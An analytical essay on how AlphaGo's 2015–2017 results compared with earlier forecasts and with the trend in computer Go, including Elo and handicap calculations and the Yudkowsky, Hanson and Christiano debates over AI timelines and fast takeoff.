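# How AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol affected AI forecasts, timelines and investment

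## The match and the forecasts made before it

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, developed by DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Many people had expected that to take about another ten years. The match is now often cited in arguments about how fast AI advances and how well anyone can predict its progress.

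Those arguments often treat three separate events as one. AlphaGo first beat a professional player, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. AlphaGo played Lee in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned the game without human examples, followed in October 2017.

### How AlphaGo played

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but the methods that succeeded in chess did not work in Go. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the resulting positions, largely by counting pieces. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explained why this approach fails in Go. A player has about 40 legal moves per turn in chess but can have more than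 250 in Go, and Go games last longer, so there are soon too many possible sequences for any computer to search. The three researchers considered scoring an even bigger obstacle, because a stone's value depends on all the other stones and on which groups will eventually survive.

From about 2005, Go programmers got round the scoring problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by sampling many possible continuations and favouring those that tend to win. In the simplest version, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records the winner and starts again. If one move leads to a win in 73 percent of these playouts and another in 54 percent, the program rates the first move higher and explores it more. By 2014 a program of this kind, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional who gave it a four-stone head start.

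One way to measure strength in Go is by handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. Each stone makes up for a difference of roughly one amateur grade. Amateur grades run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, up through the dan grades to about 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), the top grades seem to be closer together than the lower ones. Researchers also use Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. A gap of 230 points corresponds to about one amateur dan and gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning.

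AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network: a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates who is winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how they were trained in stages. The policy network first learned to imitate human players from 30 million positions on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group. A copy of it then improved through reinforcement learning, playing earlier versions of itself and receiving a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

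The value network was harder to train. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. To avoid this, the team had the program play about 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each.

During a game, each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The search therefore tries plausible moves early, and the bonus shrinks as visits increase. At the end of the branch, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate v with the result z of one fast playout, as (1 − λ)v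 + λz. An even mix, λ = 0.5, worked best. AlphaGo then plays the move it has visited most. The policy network trained to imitate people guided the search better than a stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues supposed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. A version running on many machines played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the European championship three years in a row. Fan lost all five formal games, played between 5 and 9 October 2015, but won two of five informal games at a faster pace. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before.

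Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* placed Fan outside the world's top 300, so far below Lee that a lifetime of training would not have closed the gap. Lee studied the five published games and concluded that he could beat the program, but it improved greatly through further self-play before they met in Seoul.

DeepMind's chief executive kept a running account of the match, which carried a $1 million prize, in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). AlphaGo won the first three games, on 9, 10 and 12 March, which settled the match. It held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game, on 13 March, but Lee found a brilliant move 78, AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and Lee won. The fifth game, on 15 March, stayed close almost to the end, and Lee resigned after 280 moves.

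### Was it a decade early?

Hassabis called the victory a milestone reached "a decade earlier than many predicted". In January, Silver and colleagues had written that people believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away, citing three works, two of which are surveys of computer game-playing from 2000 and 2002. A prediction made in 2002 that such a win was at least ten years away would have been correct, since AlphaGo beat Fan thirteen years later.

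The estimate in Alan Levinovitz's 2014 *Wired* article came from one person, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone. Levinovitz asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. Later reports omitted that caveat and attributed the estimate to experts in general. A summary of the article on Big Think had "experts" predicting at least ten years, and in February 2016 CTV News reported that experts had predicted a decade. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, made the same remark that year, according to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

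Like Coulom, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a win could be about a decade away. He wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs had lately gained about one dan a year and, if that continued, might beat the world champion in about ten years. This was a fair extrapolation from the figures then available. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* lists one leading program's rank on KGS as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. But in July 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues, who had built a strong Go program themselves, wrote that progress had been slower over the past few years. They expected programs to match the best humans "eventually" and gave no date.

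Other forecasts came much closer. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, made much the same prediction as Coulom, but in 2007, so he was late by only a year or two. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and projected superhuman play in four years, about a year too early. He had some luck, because he based his projection on years of rapid improvement. Had he redone it in 2014, the slowdown would probably have pushed his date back. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

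Coulom, Bostrom and Schaeffer's group had all published their forecasts by the middle of 2014. In December 2014 two teams, one of them at DeepMind, independently showed that deep neural networks could predict expert Go moves far better than older methods. Without any search, one of the networks beat a traditional program in 86% of games. Chess Programming Wiki lists an *MIT Technology Review* headline from that month saying that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. Bowling gave his answer a few weeks later. The long forecasts therefore describe expectations before the decisive technique arrived in Go, and they are poor evidence of what a well-informed person thought in 2015.

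Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, had put the question to Bowling. In an essay written between the two AlphaGo matches, Brundage said he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts expected of computer Go, and he thought the "decade" claims were arguably cherry-picked. He also asked how much of the result to credit to hardware, data and effort. His objection to the "decade" claims is sound, but it applies to his own examples too. One remark from Bowling at a conference is no better a sample than one remark from Coulom after a tournament, and nobody knows what the median expert would have said.

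Some of the surprise was real. On the day the Fan Hui paper appeared, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions from AI researchers. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that the field had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Victoria Krakovna said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade.

### When opinion moved

Forecasting sites, which publish the combined probability estimates of volunteers, are a better record of what people expected than memory is. On 22 December 2015, a user named Adrian opened a question on one such site, Metaculus, titled *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* at Go. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives the combined forecast as 30% before the Fan Hui news and 90% after it. Some retellings give the earlier figure as about 20%, but 30% is better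 supported.

The initial 30% forecast was less pessimistic than it looks because the question required a win within one calendar year, though against any professional, not only a champion. A steady 30% chance per year implies better than even odds by the end of the second year, far sooner than a decade. Hassabis had also hinted at a breakthrough before the question opened, so some of that 30% may reflect the hint. Astral Codex Ten recalls that the crowd stopped at 90% because of doubts about whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count. A simpler explanation is that Fan had lost in 2015 and the question was about 2016.

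Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, judging from AlphaGo's October games that it was a few levels below him. But he told reporters that the result would be hard to guess in a year or two, and American Go E-Journal's *Man vs. Machine* (2016) carried his statement on 22 February that he was confident of winning "at least this time". Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Conn that the world champion was considerably stronger than Fan, but that he could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer.

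Unlike Lee, the crowds on forecasting sites favored AlphaGo. On 8 March, the eve of the match, the forecast chance of an AlphaGo win was 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks.

These numbers came into dispute in 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the pace of AI progress with the researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had taken the Fan Hui result as a sign that little time might remain. During the debate, he recalled that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and that he had not disagreed. A reader looked up the two sites and called the statement false. Yudkowsky replied that both sites were open to everyone, whereas he had meant superforecasters. He linked to an example but warned that his memory of having read it might be false.

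The superforecaster in the example did put AlphaGo's chances far below the crowd's estimate. He gave it 10%, and later 5%, on Good Judgment Open. He reasoned that Fan would be very lucky to win one even game in ten against Lee, yet Fan had taken two games off AlphaGo. He also pointed out that chess computers had needed nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating the world champion, while AlphaGo had five months. And he accepted a Go commentator's argument that a program playing mostly against itself would stop improving. Another user objected that DeepMind had picked the date and put up the prize, which it would hardly have done if it had only a 5% chance of winning. The superforecaster did not want to read too much into that, although it was the better argument and required no knowledge of Go.

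A second superforecaster on the same site gave 8%, but admitted that part of the number was "playing the game" of the site's scoring. Two people are too few to represent superforecasters as a group, and neither side in 2021 produced a figure for the group. Yudkowsky's memory is therefore plausible for some superforecasters and unproven for the rest, but it is wrong for the crowds as a whole. Even on Metaculus, where 20% was a fairly common answer, more than four in five forecasters gave a higher one.

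Forecasters were more surprised in January 2016, when the Metaculus figure moved by about 60 points, than in March, by which time they already thought an AlphaGo victory more likely than not. The public had mostly heard from Lee and his colleagues, and was shocked in March. When AlphaGo was two games up, Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia described palpable shock in Go circles, where the top professionals had been confident of an overwhelming human win. By then the forecasters had become too confident in AlphaGo. On Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, they gave Lee a 25% chance, or about 9% per game if his chances were the same in each, and he won the second of the three.

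## Whether AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go

AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go if it was stronger than programs would have been by the same date at the earlier rate of progress. People's surprise in January 2016 does not by itself show that progress had sped up, because a result that follows the trend can still surprise people who never looked at it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and has now jumped to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls anything from 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

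The investigation's researchers picked 38 trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and 20 of them had at least one jump of ten years or more. The ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 had no jump that large, and AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, did not produce one either. Go was not among the completed case studies. AI Impacts has a separate page on Go, but it only estimates how long programs took to cross the human range. It puts the time from beginner to superhuman level at more than 30 years and dates superhuman play to 2017. The estimates of how far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend therefore come from individuals, who disagree.

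### The trend before AlphaGo

The usual source for the earlier rate is Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that the early estimates are poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

Progress was also uneven. Until 2000, the Ing Challenge matched each year's best program against strong young players, with larger prizes for winning at smaller handicaps. Programs in the contest gained a little under a stone a year on average, but the smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three-year period. A gain of four stones in a year would therefore have had a precedent in 2016, though not at that level of play.

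The true rate may have been lower than one stone a year. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a web page last updated in February 2016, uses games between people and programs to estimate the programs' grades. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, beat two of three 6-dan trainees who each gave it 11 stones, which puts Handtalk at around 6 kyu. If programs reached 5 dan in 2012, they had gained ten grades in about 15 years, or two-thirds of a stone a year. At that rate, a leap of any given size equals 50% more years of progress than it would at one stone a year.

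### The claim of a decade

On 27 January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that the Fan Hui result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and that Silver and colleagues at DeepMind had observed this too. In fact, they had reported only what people expected and had not measured a trend.

He later made a more careful argument, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. He wrote that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, but that it "broke trends on Go performance". Many small technical steps led to AlphaGo, he argued, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength.

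The best evidence for a sizable jump comes from handicap games. The single-machine version of AlphaGo gave its opponents four handicap stones and still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A 77% win rate corresponds to nearly one more stone, so this version was four or five stones stronger than Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs. The version that beat Fan ran on many machines and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which adds roughly another stone. By this estimate, it was five or six stones ahead of Crazy Stone, which is five or six years of progress at Grace's rate.

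### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Brundage argued that such comparisons compare a very large project with very small ones. AlphaGo's largest configuration used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program was reported to have used. AlphaGo also learned from a large collection of human games. About 15 to 20 people worked on it, while one or two people at Facebook had built a rival program, darkforest. Grace had found that individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most of the earlier programs.

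Brundage also pointed out that rival programs were improving. Darkforest had gained two or three dan within a few months and held a solid 5-dan rank. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range on KGS, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. Brundage granted that AlphaGo may have come a few years early, but he did not think it obvious that the program had departed from a trend that properly allowed for the new inputs.

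The hardware part of this argument is weaker than the figures suggest. The configuration with 280 GPUs was the largest in a scaling test, whereas the version that played Fan used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Even that cluster, with more than 20 times as many processors of each kind as the single machine, made AlphaGo only about one stone stronger. Brundage made a stronger point when he noted that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000. The chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) gives Crazy Stone a rating of about 1,900, so on the most modest hardware AlphaGo would have been only a stone or so ahead of it.

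But Grace estimated that faster hardware also accounted for about half of the earlier progress in Go. A comparison that removes all hardware gains from AlphaGo's improvement must also remove them from the trend, which leaves a trend of about half a stone a year. A comparison with the full trend should subtract only the part of AlphaGo's gain that came from computing power beyond the normal increase.

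The large team and the data behind AlphaGo help to explain why Go programs improved when they did, and they make it less likely that one clever idea was responsible. They are no reason to lower estimates of how much playing strength jumped, because they do not make the program any weaker.

### Christiano's calculation

Christiano made the most detailed attempt to quantify AlphaGo's jump in strength, in a September 2021 conversation whose transcript he published with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He first measured progress in stones, noting that programs had gained about one a year from 1980 to 2015 and had reached 4 or 5 amateur dan by 2012. The version that beat Fan some four years later was four or five stones stronger, and he attributed one of those stones to extra computing power. This is almost exactly the old rate. The best humans were only one or two stones stronger still, because professional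 grades lie close together, so he saw no great discontinuity in beating them.

The graph of human–computer games supports him on this point. Its author counts a professional grade as a third of a stone, which makes a 9-dan professional equal to a 9-dan amateur. On that scale, programs rose from 5 dan in 2012 to 9 dan in 2016, a gain of four stones in four years.

Christiano then said this understated the jump, because AlphaGo was a prototype still improving quickly. The best later system had gained about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of trend. He thought computing power explained about three of those stones, and his final estimate was five or six years ahead of schedule.

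Yudkowsky distrusted the unit used to measure progress, and suspected that somebody had searched the past for one that made the curve look smooth. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He thought going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. He also doubted that the 5-dan programs had been that strong, except perhaps under narrow conditions such as particular time limits.

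The suspicion about hindsight is wrong. Grace's report, with its graphs in kyu and dan, dates from December 2013, almost two years before AlphaGo played Fan, and Christiano gave much the same answer. He added that by a "stone" he meant a fixed difference in Elo, the 230 points that DeepMind equates with one amateur grade. He then redid the calculation in Elo points, and the result changed a good deal. The old rate was about 200 points a year, and the later system stood about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

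3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress, and 16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule.

From this he subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences at the top, which left seven to nine years. He later added that his best guess was probably ten years, twice the figure he had granted a few hours earlier.

### Checking the figures

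The ratings Christiano cited for AlphaZero actually belong to AlphaGo Zero, and come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. AlphaZero is a more general program that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGo Zero started from random play, had one neural network in place of the separate policy and value networks, and used no playouts. A first version trained for three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee. A larger one trained for 40 days, played 29 million games against itself and reached a rating of 5,185.

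That is about 3,300 points above Crazy Stone, so Christiano's figure of 3,200 is about right. The same calculation gives a different answer for each version of AlphaGo. The table below uses ratings from Silver and colleagues, a starting point of Crazy Stone at 1,900 in 2012, and the old rate of 200 points a year. AlphaGo Master is the version that beat top professionals 60–0 in online games.

| Version | Date | Elo | Gain over Crazy Stone | Worth, at the old rate | Ahead of trend |
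|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,244 | 6 years | 3 years |
| Beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 1,839 | 9 years | 5 years |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 2,958 | 15 years | 10 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 3,285 | 16 years | 11 years |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee was about five years ahead of the trend when measured in Elo, but on trend when measured in grades. Christiano also conceded this when he said he had understated how much of the gap lay in reaching Lee's level.

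The two measures seem to diverge between the strong amateurs and the weaker professionals. In *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a discussion on a Go forum, one player put Fan at about 3,000 Elo and Lee at 3,600. The seven professional grades between them would then be worth an average of less than 90 points each, compared with 230 for an amateur grade. So the professional grades are also close together in Elo, which Yudkowsky had wondered about. But Fan would be 1,100 points above Crazy Stone, or nearly five amateur grades, while the usual conversion puts a 2-dan professional less than two grades above a 5-dan amateur.

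The handicap games are consistent with the Elo ratings. If the program that beat Fan was five or six stones stronger than Crazy Stone, and Fan was one or two stones weaker than that program, then Crazy Stone was about four stones weaker than Fan. The leading programs may therefore have been weaker than their KGS ranks implied, as Yudkowsky suspected, or they may just have played handicap games badly. On balance, the win over Lee probably came a few years early, as Brundage had allowed.

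The opposite objection applies to AlphaGo Zero, because Elo probably overstates its lead. *Truth from zero* (2017) puts it more than 1,500 points above the best human players. The player on the Go forum calculated that with this lead AlphaGo Zero should be able to give the top human about nine stones, but thought even half that was a stretch. Yudkowsky similarly said he would not have been shocked if a perfect player could not beat Lee while giving him nine stones. If the real figure is four and a half, AlphaGo Zero would be eight or nine stones stronger than the 5-dan programs of 2012, and three or four years ahead of trend instead of eleven.

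It is hard to say how much self-play inflated the ratings. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, which implies a difference of about 360 points, close to the 327 between their ratings. The ratings are therefore consistent with each other, but they come mostly from games between closely related DeepMind programs.

Hardware cannot account for much of the gain. By Grace's figures, doubling the computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. Gaining 3,200 points that way would take at least 32 doublings, or more than four billion times the computing power. AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while the version that beat Lee used 48.

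### The years from 2011 to 2015

Christiano's starting date of 2012 is also questionable. DeepMind tested Crazy Stone as one of the strongest programs on sale when the Fan Hui paper was written, not as a program from 2012. If the 1,900 rating is for 2015, AlphaGo Zero made its 16 years of progress in two years instead of five, which put it 14 years ahead of the trend.

In a 2025 online debate about AI risk, one participant suggested that Go programs had gone instantly from being useless as training partners to far outstripping any human. Another replied that the program Zen was already 5 dan in 2011, stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists, and that he knew people who trained against it. He thought that by 2014 it was useful even to players preparing for professional certification. He accepted as accurate the popular summary that programs went from never having beaten a professional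 to world champion in six months, but said it makes the progress look more abrupt than it was because it leaves out the years when programs were about as strong as the best amateurs.

He is right about the summary, and programs clearly did not leap from beginner to champion, but that does not mean they improved steadily over those years. If they improved only slowly between 2012 and 2015, as Schaeffer's group thought at the time, they had fallen behind the old trend before AlphaGo appeared, and part of AlphaGo's gain only brought them back to it. That part counts as normal progress if the long trend is extended from 2012, but as a jump if AlphaGo is compared with the last program before it.

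### One jump or several

AI Impacts measures each advance from the previous data point and requires ten years of progress in a single step, which none of the AlphaGo versions achieved. At a rate of 200 points a year, the version that beat Fan was about six years ahead of Crazy Stone. The version that beat Lee added three years, Master added between five and six, and AlphaGo Zero added less than two. Christiano gets ten years by adding several steps together and subtracting the time that passed.

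Whether AlphaGo broke the trend depends partly on how often DeepMind made its progress public. If DeepMind had kept the program secret until October 2017, the same progress would have counted as one discontinuity of well over ten years. Related questions, raised on Issawiki, are whether there was a jump inside DeepMind and how good the team's second-best design was. DeepMind has published only part of the answer. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly during training, but after only 36 hours it overtook the version that beat Lee.

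They also tested how much the network's design mattered by training four networks on the same games. Replacing the older design with a residual network, which makes it practical to use many more layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Each gain equaled three years of progress at the old rate. Between the Fan match and AlphaGo Zero, the best rating rose by about 1,000 points a year, five times as fast as before.

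## What AlphaGo was taken to show about human-level AI

How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend in Go matters to forecasts of human-level AI only if Go has something in common with the rest of intelligence. Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that it does. He thought AlphaGo was a reason for shorter timelines, meaning earlier forecasts of human-level AI. He also thought it supported his view that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, would be fast and happen inside a single project.

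### A sign that time was short

Yudkowsky posted his first reaction on Facebook on 27 January 2016, when DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. He wrote that people sometimes asked him what would indicate that little time remained, and that AlphaGo's win was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov or self-driving cars. He said he had already told people privately that he would take it as a warning if a neural network suddenly played Go far above the trend.

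The search methods that work in chess fail in Go, and human masters rely heavily on intuition. Yudkowsky attributed this intuition to the human cortex, which he thought uses a learning method general enough to pick up even Go. AlphaGo's networks now did a similar job, and a single DeepMind design had earlier learned to play dozens of old Atari video games. He thought these results together might mean that AI researchers were getting close to learning methods that generalize as the cortex does. They alarmed him because they suggested that human intelligence is not very complicated and that researchers had already found some of its foundations. He did not claim that deep learning itself would lead to human-level AI.

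The comparison between AlphaGo's neural network and the cortex is the weak step in the argument. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) estimated that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo therefore needed around 2,000 times as much practice, and it could still only play Go. Its win is good evidence that a neural network can replace intuition where practice games are easy to generate, but much weaker evidence that the network learns in the way people do.

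Yudkowsky also described a possible next sign: a similar jump in machine programming, with AI doing tasks that people had thought impossibly hard for it but still falling short of human level. AI systems have since become very good at programming, but he gave no date or measure, so it is hard to say whether they got there by the kind of jump he meant.

His colleagues' timelines did become shorter. In April 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that its senior staff had come to think an early arrival of human-level AI more likely, partly because AI research had become more exciting and better funded. A participant in a later online discussion recalled that AlphaGo's early arrival had been an important update for Yudkowsky and much of MIRI. It may well have been, but MIRI dated the reassessment to after August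 2016, at least five months after the Lee match, so AlphaGo was probably not the only cause.

### One company with one insight

In 2008, Yudkowsky had debated AI takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, which both men called "foom". Hanson expected many firms to advance together, each supplying specialized components to the others. During the Lee match, Yudkowsky wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that, as far as he could tell, everything about AlphaGo had gone as his side had predicted.

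As far as Yudkowsky knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs. It had kept Monte Carlo tree search but used few of the small refinements that made the best open-source programs strong. Its Atari system had similarly not needed an expert on each game. In 2008 Yudkowsky had pointed out that AI companies did not trade components with each other. Hanson had replied that they would once AI was good enough, but they still did not in 2016, when AI was much better.

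Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that, with AlphaGo, it had taken only five months to get from the first person on Mars to overpopulation. He thought a company could similarly get an exciting result with a more general algorithm, put research and computing power into it, and have something far more powerful five months later.

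This account gives DeepMind's insight too much credit. Two teams had shown in December 2014 that neural networks could predict expert moves, and Facebook was building a Go program on the same idea. DeepMind was well ahead by October 2015, but it also had more people and computers.

Yudkowsky also argued that AI spends very little time at human level. He had said beforehand that a 3–2 result would surprise him most, because DeepMind had fixed the date in advance and was unlikely to have made exactly enough progress for an even match. He wrote that AlphaGo had been about as good as the best humans for "a week in late January". The Elo ratings support a less extreme version of his claim. AlphaGo passed Lee within five months of beating Fan, after Go programs had spent decades at amateur level. But in March it led Lee by only about 140 points, which gives an expected win rate of about 69%.

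When Yudkowsky wrote the post after the second game, he believed that AlphaGo's lead was much larger than it appeared. AlphaGo maximizes its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so he suspected that positions that looked even to professionals were already lost for Lee, and that the AlphaGo moves they called mistakes were sound. He concluded that people facing something smarter than themselves may not notice that they have lost until the end.

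After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that the result at least partly invalidated the post. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", playing many moves too clever for people to understand and a few that were simply bad. He also conceded that people might be able to find and exploit a superhuman program's flaws for longer than he had thought. A commenter on Hanson's blog disagreed, arguing that nothing had malfunctioned and that AlphaGo was just somewhat better than Lee. The ratings support the commenter for March 2016, but not for long afterward, since by January 2017 AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0.

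### Hanson's objection

Hanson replied the same month. He accepted that a small, secretive team inside a firm sometimes makes a large advance in one product. A nation's economy grows much more steadily, because it combines the work of many teams and no single innovation changes much of it. Human-level AI would have to be competent at almost every mental task that matters to the economy, so he thought its progress should be similarly steady. He saw AlphaGo as more like a single product, and even if a small team had produced a sudden gain in Go, that would not be unusual for software.

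Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organization, recorded a related argument in its April notes on Hanson's views. Hanson believed that the brain has many different modules and that a single task may use several of them, so improving one module helps only a little. If a task spends equal time in ten modules, making one of them infinitely fast saves only a tenth of the total time. He therefore doubted that a few more innovations like AlphaGo's would be enough for human-level AI.

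The computer scientist Michael Littman agreed that the match showed little about general intelligence, but for a different reason. He argued in Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* that machines will probably beat people at any well-defined task, because a specialized tool doesn't have to be able to do other jobs. A handaxe digs up roots better than a hand but is no good for holding a spear. On this view, AlphaGo won because it was narrow, and its victory was not a step towards general intelligence.

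Hanson allowed that a local takeoff was possible. He said he would be persuaded by a dataset of software projects in which some class of AI programs combined unusual breadth with unusually large gains. Neither man had such a dataset, and AlphaGo could not substitute for one because it was a single program that played only Go.

### The second round, over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero was simpler than its predecessors but stronger, which made it better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument. It also counts somewhat against Littman's argument, because it played better with less built-in knowledge of Go, although each trained copy still played only Go.

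In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky compared AlphaGo Zero with what he remembered of Hanson's position. Hanson had argued that accumulated knowledge of each field matters more than a system's basic design, but AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and improved. Hanson had also argued that a single lab could not get far ahead because it would need components from many other companies, but DeepMind had built AlphaGo Zero alone, with a simple design. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky had originally based his case for a fast takeoff mostly on such self-improvement, and he now thought that very rapid gains were possible without it.

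Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen how fast AlphaGo would progress. He had lost money betting against that speed, because reality turned out to be further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's was. This supports his theory in an odd way, since the speed was evidence against Hanson but also showed that Yudkowsky's model had not been good enough to predict Go.

Hanson answered that the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He considered average progress across all those tasks slow, and had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool that beat people at particular jobs, as sorting algorithms and linear regression already did. He argued that useful software mostly consists of complicated combinations of such tools, and he saw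 no sign that AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed.

One reader replied that Hanson was treating weak evidence as no evidence. Older game programs had many parts designed for a particular game, and AlphaGo Zero had done better without them. Another reader, who found Hanson the more convincing of the two, mentioned long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex when asked what would change his mind. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence.

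Large language models have since provided some of it. A single network with a fairly simple design can now write, translate and program, which counts against Hanson's view that broad ability requires a complicated system. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did without, turned out to be very useful outside Go. Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can teach itself, and answered that people had still needed centuries to learn it. That answer is inadequate because self-play works in Go thanks to rules that provide a perfect simulation and an undisputed winner, and most work in an economy has neither.

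### Would a valuable technology jump like that?

In 2021, Christiano argued that AlphaGo could improve so much because hardly anyone had invested in computer Go, which left large improvements for the first well-funded team to find. This objection did not depend on whether Go is narrow. When a technology becomes valuable, many more people look for improvements and find the easy ones early, so jumps become much rarer. In the transcript he and colleagues published, Christiano described deep learning as this kind of industry, growing quickly and increasingly predictably, with new ideas often worth no more than a modest increase in model size. Chess fits the pattern, since it had attracted far more effort than Go and the ratings of chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years of progress.

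Yudkowsky thought human-level AI would be more like an invention than an industry. In a conversation with Christiano a week earlier, he used the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. An hour before that, the reactor was almost critical, but an almost critical reactor produces very little power. Similarly, an AI system with 95% of the necessary technology might have far less than 10% of the impact. He also doubted that investors would make the change more gradual. Even heavily traded financial markets had reacted late to Covid, and far fewer people are in a position to invest in AI research.

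Christiano replied that the atomic bomb was about the most extreme case in history, and even that had taken years, tens of billions of dollars and a country with about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He asked for other examples of valuable technologies that had arrived so suddenly. He granted that if AI systems came to improve AI the way AlphaZero had improved at Go, the improvement would be extremely fast.

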